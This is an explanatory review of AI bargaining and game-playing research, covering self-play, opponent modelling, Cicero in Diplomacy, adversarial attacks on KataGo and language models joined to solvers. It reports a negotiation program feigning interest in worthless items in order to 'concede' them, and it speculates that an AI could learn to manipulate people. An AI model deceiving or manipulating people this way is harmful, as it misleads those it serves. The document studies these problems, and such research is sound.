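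An early experiment with negotiation did something similar. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 conversations in which two paid participants divided some books, hats and balls. The full set was worth ten points to each person, but the two valued the items differently and saw only their own values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers trained a network to imitate these conversations, then let it practise against a fixed copy of itself, rewarding it for points. They also tried planning, in which the program simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message. The table gives average scores out of ten and counts a failed negotiation as zero.

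| Version | Score against the imitating program | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 77% |
| With practice | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57% |

Practice with a simulated partner raised the program's score against that partner but lowered it against people. The simulated partner tended to give in when the program repeated a demand, but people often preferred no deal, even though it earned them nothing. When the version with both practice and planning reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. It also sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could later "concede" it.

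Language models are now far larger than the networks of 2017, but the people they simulate are still too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the service program made a mistake, which the paper calls an "easy mode". Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

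A simulator of people is more useful for training when it has learned from what people actually write. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small chatbot against different simulated users and had 283 people judge the results. Training against a language model told to play a user brought no measurable gain, with people preferring the trained chatbot to the original 51% of the time. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained chatbot 58% of the time. In automated tests, making that simulator larger brought further gains, while making the role-playing one larger did not. The study concerned helpful conversation, where both sides want the same thing. A simulator for negotiation would also have to reproduce how people behave when someone tries to gain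 an advantage over them.

Programs have become much better at bargaining in simulation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized language model, after training that rewarded profit, gained more than twice as much from its deals as GPT-5.4 did. Lewis and colleagues' program also excelled in simulation, so such gains still need to be tested with people.

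### Drift away from human language

Lewis and colleagues kept the simulated partner fixed because, when they let both programs learn, the two drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on points, so nothing favoured English over any other code. If one program repeats a word when claiming a larger share, and the other learns to respond to the repetition, both can score more points, but someone who joined the conversation later would not know what the repetition meant.

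In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved a related result for a single language model rewarded only for correct answers. They define drift as the average statistical divergence between human text and the model's text. Such a reward sets no limit on how far the model's written reasoning can drift, whereas training by imitation does. They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward the model could reach, although the theorem does not establish by how much. The proofs cover a model's reasoning, not conversations between agents, but the cause is similar because the reward ignores the wording in both cases. In their experiments, separate training runs from the same starting model also developed different language habits. A program that learned one such private language might therefore be no better prepared to communicate with another program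 than with a person.

Drift can also be subtler than gibberish. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier experiments in which agents playing reference games with each other shifted the meanings of words. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training small language models to negotiate raised the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" from 2% to 43% in a job-interview setting. The messages generally stayed polite and readable. But calling an offer final is useful only if the listener believes it, and people who hear such phrases so often may stop believing them.

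Lewis and colleagues limited drift in their remaining learner by adding one round of imitation after every four rounds of practice. Cicero's builders likewise kept its play close to human behaviour. Self-play between language models can also damage the reasoning behind the messages. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes recent systems for negotiation and word games with measures to prevent "thinking collapse", in which a model stops reasoning before it acts.

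### Practice with real people

Practising with real people avoids the problem of imitation, but it is slow and expensive. Lewis and colleagues paid each participant 15 cents per conversation. At that rate, hiring human partners for 163 million practice games would cost about $24 million, whereas training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars.

The obstacle is smaller than that comparison suggests, because a program that can already hold a conversation needs far less practice than one that starts from random moves. Lewis and colleagues used only 4,086 simulated conversations, and a company could afford to run that many short conversations with real people. Negotiations that take months and have serious consequences pose a greater difficulty, because an unfinished program could do harm while it learns.

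Records of past conversations can partly substitute for a faithful simulator, and Suh and colleagues built their better simulator from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Governments and companies do not publish as many records of their private negotiations. Even a complete archive would not show how people would respond to a new kind of offer.

### Where good simulators exist

Simulators are most faithful where the outcome depends on machinery or written rules. Air combat is a good example because engineers understand the physics of flight well. In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, had trained against other versions of itself, and it went on to beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. But the simulator gave the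 program its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in a real fight would not always know.

DARPA later moved from simulators to real aircraft. In September 2023, programs trained by reinforcement learning flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 without saying who had won. Skill learned in a simulator carried over to a real aircraft, but the teams had to make more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

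In cybersecurity, an attacker can often run an exact copy of the target software to test whether an attack works. The surrounding networks and their users are harder to copy. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2022), Kunz and colleagues trained an attacking and a defending program together in a simplified network that Microsoft designed for research. The defender became better at stopping sophisticated attackers than one that had trained alone. This supports training the two together, but the network left out most of what a real defender faces.

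Stock exchanges match orders by precise, published rules, so a program can reproduce that part of a market exactly, but how other traders will react is much less certain. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) used a mathematical model of a market to train a program that earns money by constantly offering to buy and sell. They trained it against a second program that changed market conditions to hurt it. The trading program became more cautious and outperformed programs trained without an opponent, even in tests without one. Trading firms rarely publish their methods or results, so outsiders cannot tell how much self-play has earned in real markets.

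## Equilibrium play and modelling human opponents

Even a program with a perfect simulator needs some assumption about its human opponent. It can play so that no opponent can beat it on average, or it can predict what this particular opponent will do and exploit that. The poker and Stratego programs mainly take the first approach, which relies on a theorem about two-player zero-sum games. The theorem doesn't cover negotiation or alliance-building, so programs that do those things need some information about how people behave.

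### The minimax guarantee

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. Anna can make sure of averaging at least v, and Ben can make sure that she averages no more. If u(x, y) stands for Anna's average winnings when she follows strategy x and Ben follows strategy y, then

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y) = v.

On the left, Anna works out the worst that Ben could do against each of her strategies and picks the one whose worst case is best. She needs no knowledge of Ben because she already assumes his most damaging reply, and since his gain is exactly her loss, any other reply leaves her at least as well off. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a program for both chess-like and poker-like games, calls this "perfect defence". It adds that equilibria in such games are interchangeable, so Anna and Ben can compute different ones and both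 keep their guarantees. In this notation, the exploitability of x is v − minᵧ u(x, y).

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each shape a third of the time. Suppose Ben throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Equilibrium play earns Anna 0 a round against him, as it does against everyone. Always throwing paper earns

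½ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25.

But if Ben notices and switches to scissors, she loses 1 every round. She gains on average from always throwing paper only if Ben keeps to his old habit in more than four rounds out of five.

People have habits that other people can find. Brockbank and Vul, in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, had pairs of participants play 300 rounds and found strong evidence that they exploited each other's patterns. Programs do this too. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a hobbyist's forum post, reports that the top programs won close to 80% of their matches against the other entries, whereas an equilibrium program would have won about half. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, show that a player can win nearly every round against opponents with certain behavioural biases, even without seeing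 the payoffs.

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because no throw is a mistake against an equilibrium player. In poker, folding an unbeatable hand is a mistake against anybody, so an equilibrium player profits from errors without looking for them. But it still wins much less than it could against a weak opponent. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) played a near-equilibrium poker program against a very weak one, and it won 0.093 small bets per hand. A counter-strategy built for that weak opponent won 2.17 small bets per hand.

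### Exploiting mistakes without giving up safety

The counter-strategy lost to all seven of the other programs Johanson and colleagues tried, by between 305 and 701 per hand, when folding every hand loses 750. They built six more counter-strategies the same way, usually after watching the target play 5 million hands, and all six lost to the weak program. Even when two opponents were nearly identical, a counter-strategy built for the first won about 30% less from the second than the second's own counter-strategy did. The near-equilibrium program won less from each target than the counter-strategy built for that target, but it never lost.

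The restricted Nash response is a compromise that treats the opponent model as probably right. Anna solves a modified game in which Ben follows her model of him with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts her most. At p = 0 she plays an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 she plays the best response to the model.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose Anna is 75% confident that Ben will keep favouring rock. Her restricted Nash response is to throw paper two times in three and rock otherwise. She includes rock because it beats scissors, which Ben would use to punish her frequent use of paper. This strategy earns her a sixth of a point per round if her model of Ben is right and loses at most a third of a point if it is wrong. She could get the same worst case by tossing a weighted coin between "always paper" and equilibrium play, but she would then earn only a twelfth of a point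 if the model is right. If her confidence drops below two thirds, she should go back to playing each move a third of the time.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same exploitability or less does better against the model. In their poker tests, giving up a little profit made strategies much safer. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, a response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain and was 6% as exploitable as the best response.

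An opponent can also set a trap by playing badly until the program adjusts and then punishing the adjustment. Safe exploitation methods limit the resulting losses. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines the aim as profiting from an opponent's errors while still winning at least the value of the game on average. Li and Huang relax this slightly by allowing a fixed budget of possible loss. Their program counts the opponent's actions and treats a habit as real only when it differs from equilibrium play by a clear statistical margin. It then computes restricted responses at several levels of confidence. Before using one, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against the complete strategy, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds the budget. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's gains but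 not push its possible loss over the budget. The program stayed within budget in all 36,000 hands they audited, while a simple mixture of equilibrium play and best response exceeded it 14-fold in Leduc hold'em. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) extends the limit to moves a program makes only to learn about its opponent.

All of this requires calculating the worst case, which is practical only in small games. Jeary and Turrini note that no-limit Texas hold'em is already too large for existing methods to find the equilibrium. They replace the value of the game with a lower floor, the worst result the program's own strategy could suffer. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly relaxes the standard and requires only that adapting to an opponent not make a strategy more exploitable.

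### Why the guarantee fails with more players or shared interests

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed a three-player game in the 1940s that shows the difficulty. Anna, Ben and Carla each secretly write down the name of one of the others. If two of them name each other, the third pays them half a chip each. Otherwise nobody pays. The game is zero-sum and the rules are the same for everyone, but no strategy guarantees Anna an average of at least zero, because Ben and Carla can always name each other and take her chip. Each of the three possible partnerships is an equilibrium. Which one forms depends on what the players expect of each other, and Anna can't calculate that from the rules.

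With a third player, Anna also may not gain from an opponent's mistake. In a two-player game, she gains whatever Ben loses by playing badly. If Carla is playing too, Ben's mistake may let Carla win and leave Anna worse off than if he had played well.

Some games with many players avoid the problem. *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros* (Kahn, 2019) reports that Noam Brown considered six-player poker harder than StarCraft II or Dota 2, because the players in those two games form two sides and a program can still aim for an equilibrium between them. Pluribus won at six-player poker without a guarantee, probably because poker players have so little to gain from cooperating.

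When players share interests, a program that plays perfectly with copies of itself can still fail with humans. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Cars trained only with each other could settle on any consistent rule about who goes first, which would work well among them but cause accidents among human drivers who follow a different rule. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that infinite computing power would not help, because people use only a few of the many possible conventions and self-play cannot discover which.

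*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea behind restricted Nash responses to games with several players and mixed motives, but the method needs a model of each opponent to exploit them. So for a game that requires cooperation, someone has to supply information about how people behave.

### Planning that stays close to human play

The obvious way to learn human conventions is to imitate a record of human games, but a network trained this way tends to play worse than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, improves on imitation while keeping the conventions. It searches for high-scoring moves but penalizes departures from human play.

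Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a, as the imitating network predicts it, and Q(a) the action's expected value. The program chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the program plays exactly as people do. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for playing differently.

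At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the marginal benefit of every action must be the same. For action a, that marginal benefit is Q(a) − λ ln[π(a)/τ(a)] − λ. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 80% of the time and an unusual move 20% of the time, and the familiar move is worth 0 and the unusual move 1. With λ = 1, the familiar move has a weight of 0.8 and the unusual move has a weight of 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54, so the program plays the unusual move about 40% of the time. With λ = 0.25, the unusual move's weight rises to 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9, and the program plays it about 93% of the time.

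If both moves were worth the same, the program would copy the human odds of 80 to 20 whatever the value of λ. This is how the method picks up conventions. At a junction, going first and giving way may be equally good as long as everyone agrees, so the program chooses each as often as people do. But it will never play a move that people never make, however good the move is, because τ(a) = 0.

In a real game, Q(a) depends on what the other players do, so the program applies the formula to every player repeatedly, each time using each action's average value against the choices sampled so far. In two-player zero-sum games this process approaches an approximate equilibrium, and a smaller λ gives a closer approximation.

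Jacob and colleagues tested the method in Diplomacy without messages, where players signal their intentions only through their moves. Scores there run from 0 to 1, so useful values of λ are small. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitating network and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it did about 5% better than the same search with no human anchor and also predicted human orders better.

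### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues built the method into self-play to produce Diplodocus, which also plays Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types, from those with a high λ, whose play stays close to recorded human games, to those with a low λ, who calculate more. It uses a low λ for its own play, so that it searches for strong replies to theirs.

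The researchers compared two versions of Diplodocus with two programs that make simpler assumptions: BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the imitating network, and DORA, which had learned entirely from self-play. The tournament had 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that each game contained a program, but not which player it was. The table gives average scores with one standard error. An equal share would be about 14%. Ranks are among the 43 players, human and machine, who played at least five games.

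| Program | What it assumed about others in training | Score against people | Rank | Score against a pool of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | A mixture of types, closer to human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-Low | A mixture of types, further from human play | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | They play like the imitating network | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | They play like DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

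The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large enough to take seriously. DORA's method had worked well with only two players, so its weakness here came from what it assumed about other people. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the margin of error, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, and so is Diplodocus's lead over the best humans. The results against other programs separate Diplodocus from BRBot much more clearly. The researchers' explanation is that the imitating network blunders more than people do, so a program trained to punish its blunders learns to expect too many from human opponents.

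Starting from human games was not enough either. A program that began with the human-imitating network and then trained by ordinary self-play scored only 15% against the pool, barely more than DORA. Its play became less human during training, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well. Cicero's planner later used the same family of methods in games with conversation.

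### How well fixed strategies hold up

Ataraxos, the program with the best recent result against a human champion in a two-player zero-sum game, used no model of human play. It chose its moves as if its opponent, Pim Niemeijer, were another copy of itself. The only adjustment for human opponents that Sokota and colleagues describe is randomly switching off parts of the guessing network during training, which was meant to help it cope with unfamiliar positions. Niemeijer won only one of 20 games, which is good evidence that a strong fixed strategy can withstand a determined expert who has time to study it.

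A strategy learned through self-play can still have serious weaknesses, because the minimax guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium and self-play in a large game only approximates one. Nobody can compute the exploitability of a program for Stratego or Go, but researchers can train an attacker against it and use the attacker's winnings as a lower limit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers' winnings fell from about 1 unit a round early in self-play to about 0.25 later on, so practice had made the program harder to exploit.

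The same test went much worse in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies. With less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move.

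Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It had learned to exploit one weakness in one kind of opponent, though the same attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs. Human experts could learn the attack and win without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it. One used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at a moderately superhuman setting.
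- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but still lost 42% of games to the last one when it used 65,536 search steps per move. A separate attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 steps.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. Ring attacks beat that one too.

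The defences made attacks less reliable, especially when the defender searched deeply, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions it misjudges. People can easily teach a beginner to avoid the ring attack, but KataGo did not learn a general defence from many examples.

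Niemeijer could not have mounted an attack like this. He had three weeks of games, whereas the Go attackers had a fixed target and, in one case, about 500 processor-days of practice before they won most games at a low superhuman setting. The Stratego and Go results are compatible because a fixed strategy can be very hard for a person to beat and still have a weakness that a machine can find with enough attempts.

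### What models of human choice might add

The chess and Go results in Jacob and colleagues' study show roughly how predictable people are. A network trained to imitate human play predicted 53.2% of the moves of moderately strong chess players, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. For professional Go players, search raised the figure from 57.8% to 58.5%. This accuracy is impressive for a single guess among dozens or hundreds of legal moves, but a program that relied on these guesses would be wrong nearly half the time.

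Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths studied strategic choice more broadly in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025). They collected over 90,000 human decisions in more than 2,400 simple two-player games, and a neural network trained on these decisions predicted choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. Some of the ways people depart from equilibrium are therefore regular enough for a machine to learn. But the participants were seeing each game for the first time, and the study did not measure how much a program could win by using its predictions. People may drop a habit once a program starts to profit from it.

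The value of a better opponent model depends on the game and the opponent. Programs have beaten strong players of two-player zero-sum games without one. The poker experiments show that a good model can multiply the winnings against weak players. The Diplomacy results suggest that when success requires cooperation, a program without a model of human behaviour does badly however long it trains.

### Influence over people

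Persuasion and negotiation belong mostly to the last group. A negotiator has something like a guaranteed minimum, which is whatever it can get without a deal. The equivalent for a persuader is a listener who doesn't change their mind. Anything better depends on how the other person responds, so the superhuman records in poker and Stratego are weak evidence that an AI can influence people.

Diplodocus modelled people using records of many human games, but few such records of real negotiations are public. Its model also describes people in general. Tailoring a message to one particular person is a separate skill, which experiments on persuasion test directly.

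Training a language model to resist exploitation is also harder without a computable worst case. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) penalised small language models for losing to a fixed set of aggressive opponents in poker, auctions and negotiation. In a very small poker game, the trained models gave those opponents no advantage. The researchers say this does not measure the true worst case. The Go experiments are a good reason to take that warning seriously, because each defence there also worked against the attackers it had trained on.

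The loss of the guarantee affects people as well as machines. A person who throws rock, paper and scissors at random cannot lose on average, even to a machine with a perfect model of human psychology. Conversation has no comparable safe strategy, except perhaps refusing to talk. The Go attacks show that an attacker can beat a far stronger player by finding one weakness, without being good at the game in general. An AI system might likewise find a way to manipulate people without understanding them well.

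The Go attackers, however, could practise against an exact copy of their target that never learned from its defeats. Nobody has such a copy of a person, so a manipulative system would have to practise on simulated people, who so far are easier to deal with than real ones, or on real people, who can grow suspicious and warn each other. A large service that talks with millions of people could still learn which approaches work on many of them, even if each person lets it try only once.

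## Joining language models to game-theoretic planners

Negotiation requires both conversation and strong moves. The poker and Stratego programs cannot talk. Language models can talk about anything but often choose weak moves, so researchers have connected them to planners, which are programs that calculate the best action. Meta's Cicero is the best-known example.

### How Cicero works

In each turn of Diplomacy, players talk privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero on 125,261 games from a Diplomacy website, about 40,000 of which included the players' conversations. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

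One example shows how the parts work together. Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that hurts them both. It suggests that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

Cicero first predicts each player's orders with a network that imitates people, based on the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. Imitation alone is unreliable because the network picks up accidental links between words and moves. Cicero therefore corrects the predictions with piKL, the human-regularised search from the previous section, which raises the probability of orders that would benefit the player who gives them. This process doesn't include lie detection, but it gives a promise less weight if breaking it would benefit the player who made it. In the example,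 Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw.

The other players also make deals that Cicero cannot see. To account for these deals, it samples 1,000 combinations of the players' orders and gives more weight to those whose orders fit together.

Cicero then picks the orders with the highest expected value given these predictions, after adding a small bonus for orders that a person would probably give after the same conversation. The bonus helps keep its moves consistent with its words. Here it withdraws the fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England had refused the truce, Cicero would have attacked. If England had told it to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero would have kept them there, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

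Cicero then turns the plan into an intent, a list of its own planned orders and the orders it seeks from its partner. For the partner, it selects the orders that benefit Cicero most from among those the partner is reasonably likely to give.

The language model writes a message that matches the intent. To train it to do this, the researchers used another model to label each message in the human games with the orders it implied. Experts then rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations.

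| What the language model could use | Messages consistent with the board | Messages consistent with the plan | Messages of notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and in a small test they caught 83% of it. One filter drops messages that don't fit the intent. Another estimates how a message would change the other players' orders and drops it if the change would hurt Cicero, as when a message tells a neighbour where Cicero plans to attack.

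Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it submits its latest plan. It can therefore abandon a plan it has already told someone about, which matters in the later dispute over its honesty.

Cicero finished in the top tenth of the 2022 online league, with an average score of 25.8% over 40 games, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked second among the 19 players with at least five games. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), described it as a breakthrough towards AI that "has mastered" negotiation, persuasion and working with people. But its high score could have come from good planning, good communication or both.

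### Where Cicero's strength came from

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero filled all seven seats. Three copies could send messages and the other four could not. In a third of the games, the three talked normally. In another third, only their messages about game moves got through. In the rest, the researchers replaced each message with a random one from an old human game.

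The content of the messages made almost no difference to the agent's results. In the better of the two settings with meaningful messages, a copy of the agent averaged 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). It averaged 2.8 more when playing France than when playing Russia.

This is good evidence that Cicero can play just as well against its own copies when its messages make no sense, but weaker evidence about games with people. Each talking copy had only two partners that could answer, and explanations may add little between copies that plan the same way. People might refuse to cooperate with a player that sent them random messages.

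The researchers also ran 24 games with people, which took more than 200 player-hours. Each game had two to four human players from Diplomacy forums, and Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. The gap was very large for some countries. As Austria, people averaged 1.0 supply centre at the end of the game and Cicero averaged 7.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's strategy is probably superhuman, and they report wins against top players. A match against champions, with Cicero in only one seat, would test this better.

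This time the players knew beforehand that they would face a machine, though not which seats it held. They guessed fairly well, scoring 0.81 by the end of a game on a scale where 1 means finding every machine without a false alarm. They suspected 14% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7% of other people's. They also labelled 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies and 45 of those to each other, although they wrote to Cicero only a little over twice as often. Cicero won despite this distrust, but two to four people could not easily join forces against three to five machines, so the games don't show how a single known machine would fare among six people.

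To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before the talks began, and read Cicero's plans from its records. They counted an attempt as successful if the listener then gave an order that the speaker had suggested and the listener had not planned. People and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Software identified the attempts and successes, and about a fifth of the cases it flagged were wrong, but the gap is wide. Part of the gap may reflect distrust of machines rather than the quality of Cicero's arguments.

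Cicero was therefore mainly a strong planner that could talk well enough for people to work with it. That is a real achievement, since programs trained only by self-play had done badly with people. But its wins are poor evidence that it had mastered negotiation, and it was less successful than human players at changing people's minds. This is partly due to its design, since Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how talk builds a relationship over a whole game.

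### Later designs

Cicero's planner works only for Diplomacy. Later researchers have started from general language models and divided the work in other ways.

One option is to have the language model query a solver, a program that computes equilibrium strategies. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first looked at how language models play without a solver. The models relied on rules of thumb and got basic facts wrong. GPT-4o, for example, classed a king and a ten as a weak hand to fold, though it would win roughly 60% of the time. Some models' actions also contradicted their reasoning. One small model correctly concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

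The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to send each situation to a solver and use the answer. The table shows how many chips the model won or lost over 100 games against equilibrium-based programs.

| Version of the model | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| No poker training | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained on expert-style play, no solver | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| Trained to use a solver | −3.0 | −5.0 |

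Dai and colleagues blame the remaining losses on occasional mistakes in calling the solver, but losses this small over 100 games could also be bad luck. Even if the model had used the solver perfectly, it would only have matched an equilibrium opponent. The solver supplied the strategy, which the language model explained clearly.

A solver can also guide what a language model says in conversation. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treated a conversation as a game in which each move is an instruction to a language model. The solver used counterfactual regret minimization to decide how often to give each instruction. In a fruit-trading game, the instruction set the tone, such as "assertive" or "submissive". In a debate it set the style of argument, and in a scheduling task it named the day to propose. One language model wrote the messages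 and another estimated how much each player had gained.

Across 200 generated games of each kind, switching to the solver's instructions raised a player's average payoff in all three tasks. The gain was largest in the debates, at 0.106 where a win counts as 1. The system could also extend its own list of tones, and in the fruit trades it added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" because each did well against the mixture of tones in use at the time. However, language models played both sides and awarded the points, so the gains show which tones work on a language model. People might respond differently, for example by walking away from an angry trader.

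Language models can also write the planner's code. Lehrach and colleagues had a model write the simulator but used an existing search program. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues had a model write the search program itself. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly proposed changes to the code. The system tested each new version on 50 games and built on the versions that did well. For each game, the model also wrote separate code to judge positions and suggest moves.

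The resulting search programs transferred to games that were not used in their development. With 50 milliseconds per move, they ranked above a standard search method in 62% of 19 existing games and 70% of 360 newly generated ones. But specialised programs for ten well-known games still beat them in nearly every match at medium and high difficulty. Against the easiest settings, the new programs scored 32–41% in Othello and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that search "cannot compensate for missing evaluation knowledge", meaning knowledge of which positions are good.

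The poker tests also show the risk of modelling opponents. In Leduc hold'em, adding code that guessed an opponent's cards from their actions raised the program's exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21, because the opponent could mislead it.

A fourth design has no solver. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had language models play the board game Risk against each other under time limits and without negotiation. When each model both planned and carried out its turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 games, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 won four and Kimi K2.6 won two. Ekne then had a cheaper Gemini model carry out every model's plans. Claude's plans won 10 games, those of Gemini and GPT-5.5 won eight each, and Kimi's won six, which is consistent with equally good planning. Thirty-two games are too few to rule out moderate differences, and the GPT model had changed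 between the two tests, but the results suggest that much of Gemini's first lead came from how it carried out its turns rather than from better plans. In the first test, Gemini made six or more conquests on 39% of its turns, compared with 23–29% for the other models. None of the games included a person or a conventional Risk program, so the results don't show how good any of the plans were.

### Turning an open situation into a game

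All the solvers in these designs need a list of players, a list of options and a payoff for each outcome. Outside games, someone has to supply all three. Diplomacy's rules specify the first two, so Cicero could express any intent as a set of legal orders. Its builders considered richer intents, such as a particular tone, but found them harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

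*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads an account of a situation, names two players and proposes up to ten strategies for each. The model then assigns each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. With ten strategies a side, there are 100 combinations and 200 payoffs. The system calculates the equilibria exactly, but it relies on the language model's guesses about the players, strategies and payoffs.

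A small example shows how much one guess can matter. Two governments claim the same fishing waters, and each must decide whether to send patrol boats. Each cell lists the value to government A first and the value to government B second.

| | B holds back | B patrols |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A patrols | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one side patrols, the other does better by holding back. In the equilibrium that treats both sides alike, each government patrols half the time and gets an average payoff of 2. Now suppose the language model underestimates the damage from a clash and writes 2, 2 in the bottom right cell. Patrolling then looks better whatever the other side does, so the solver's solution is for both governments to patrol every time. If they follow it and a clash is really worth 0, they both get 0 instead of 2.

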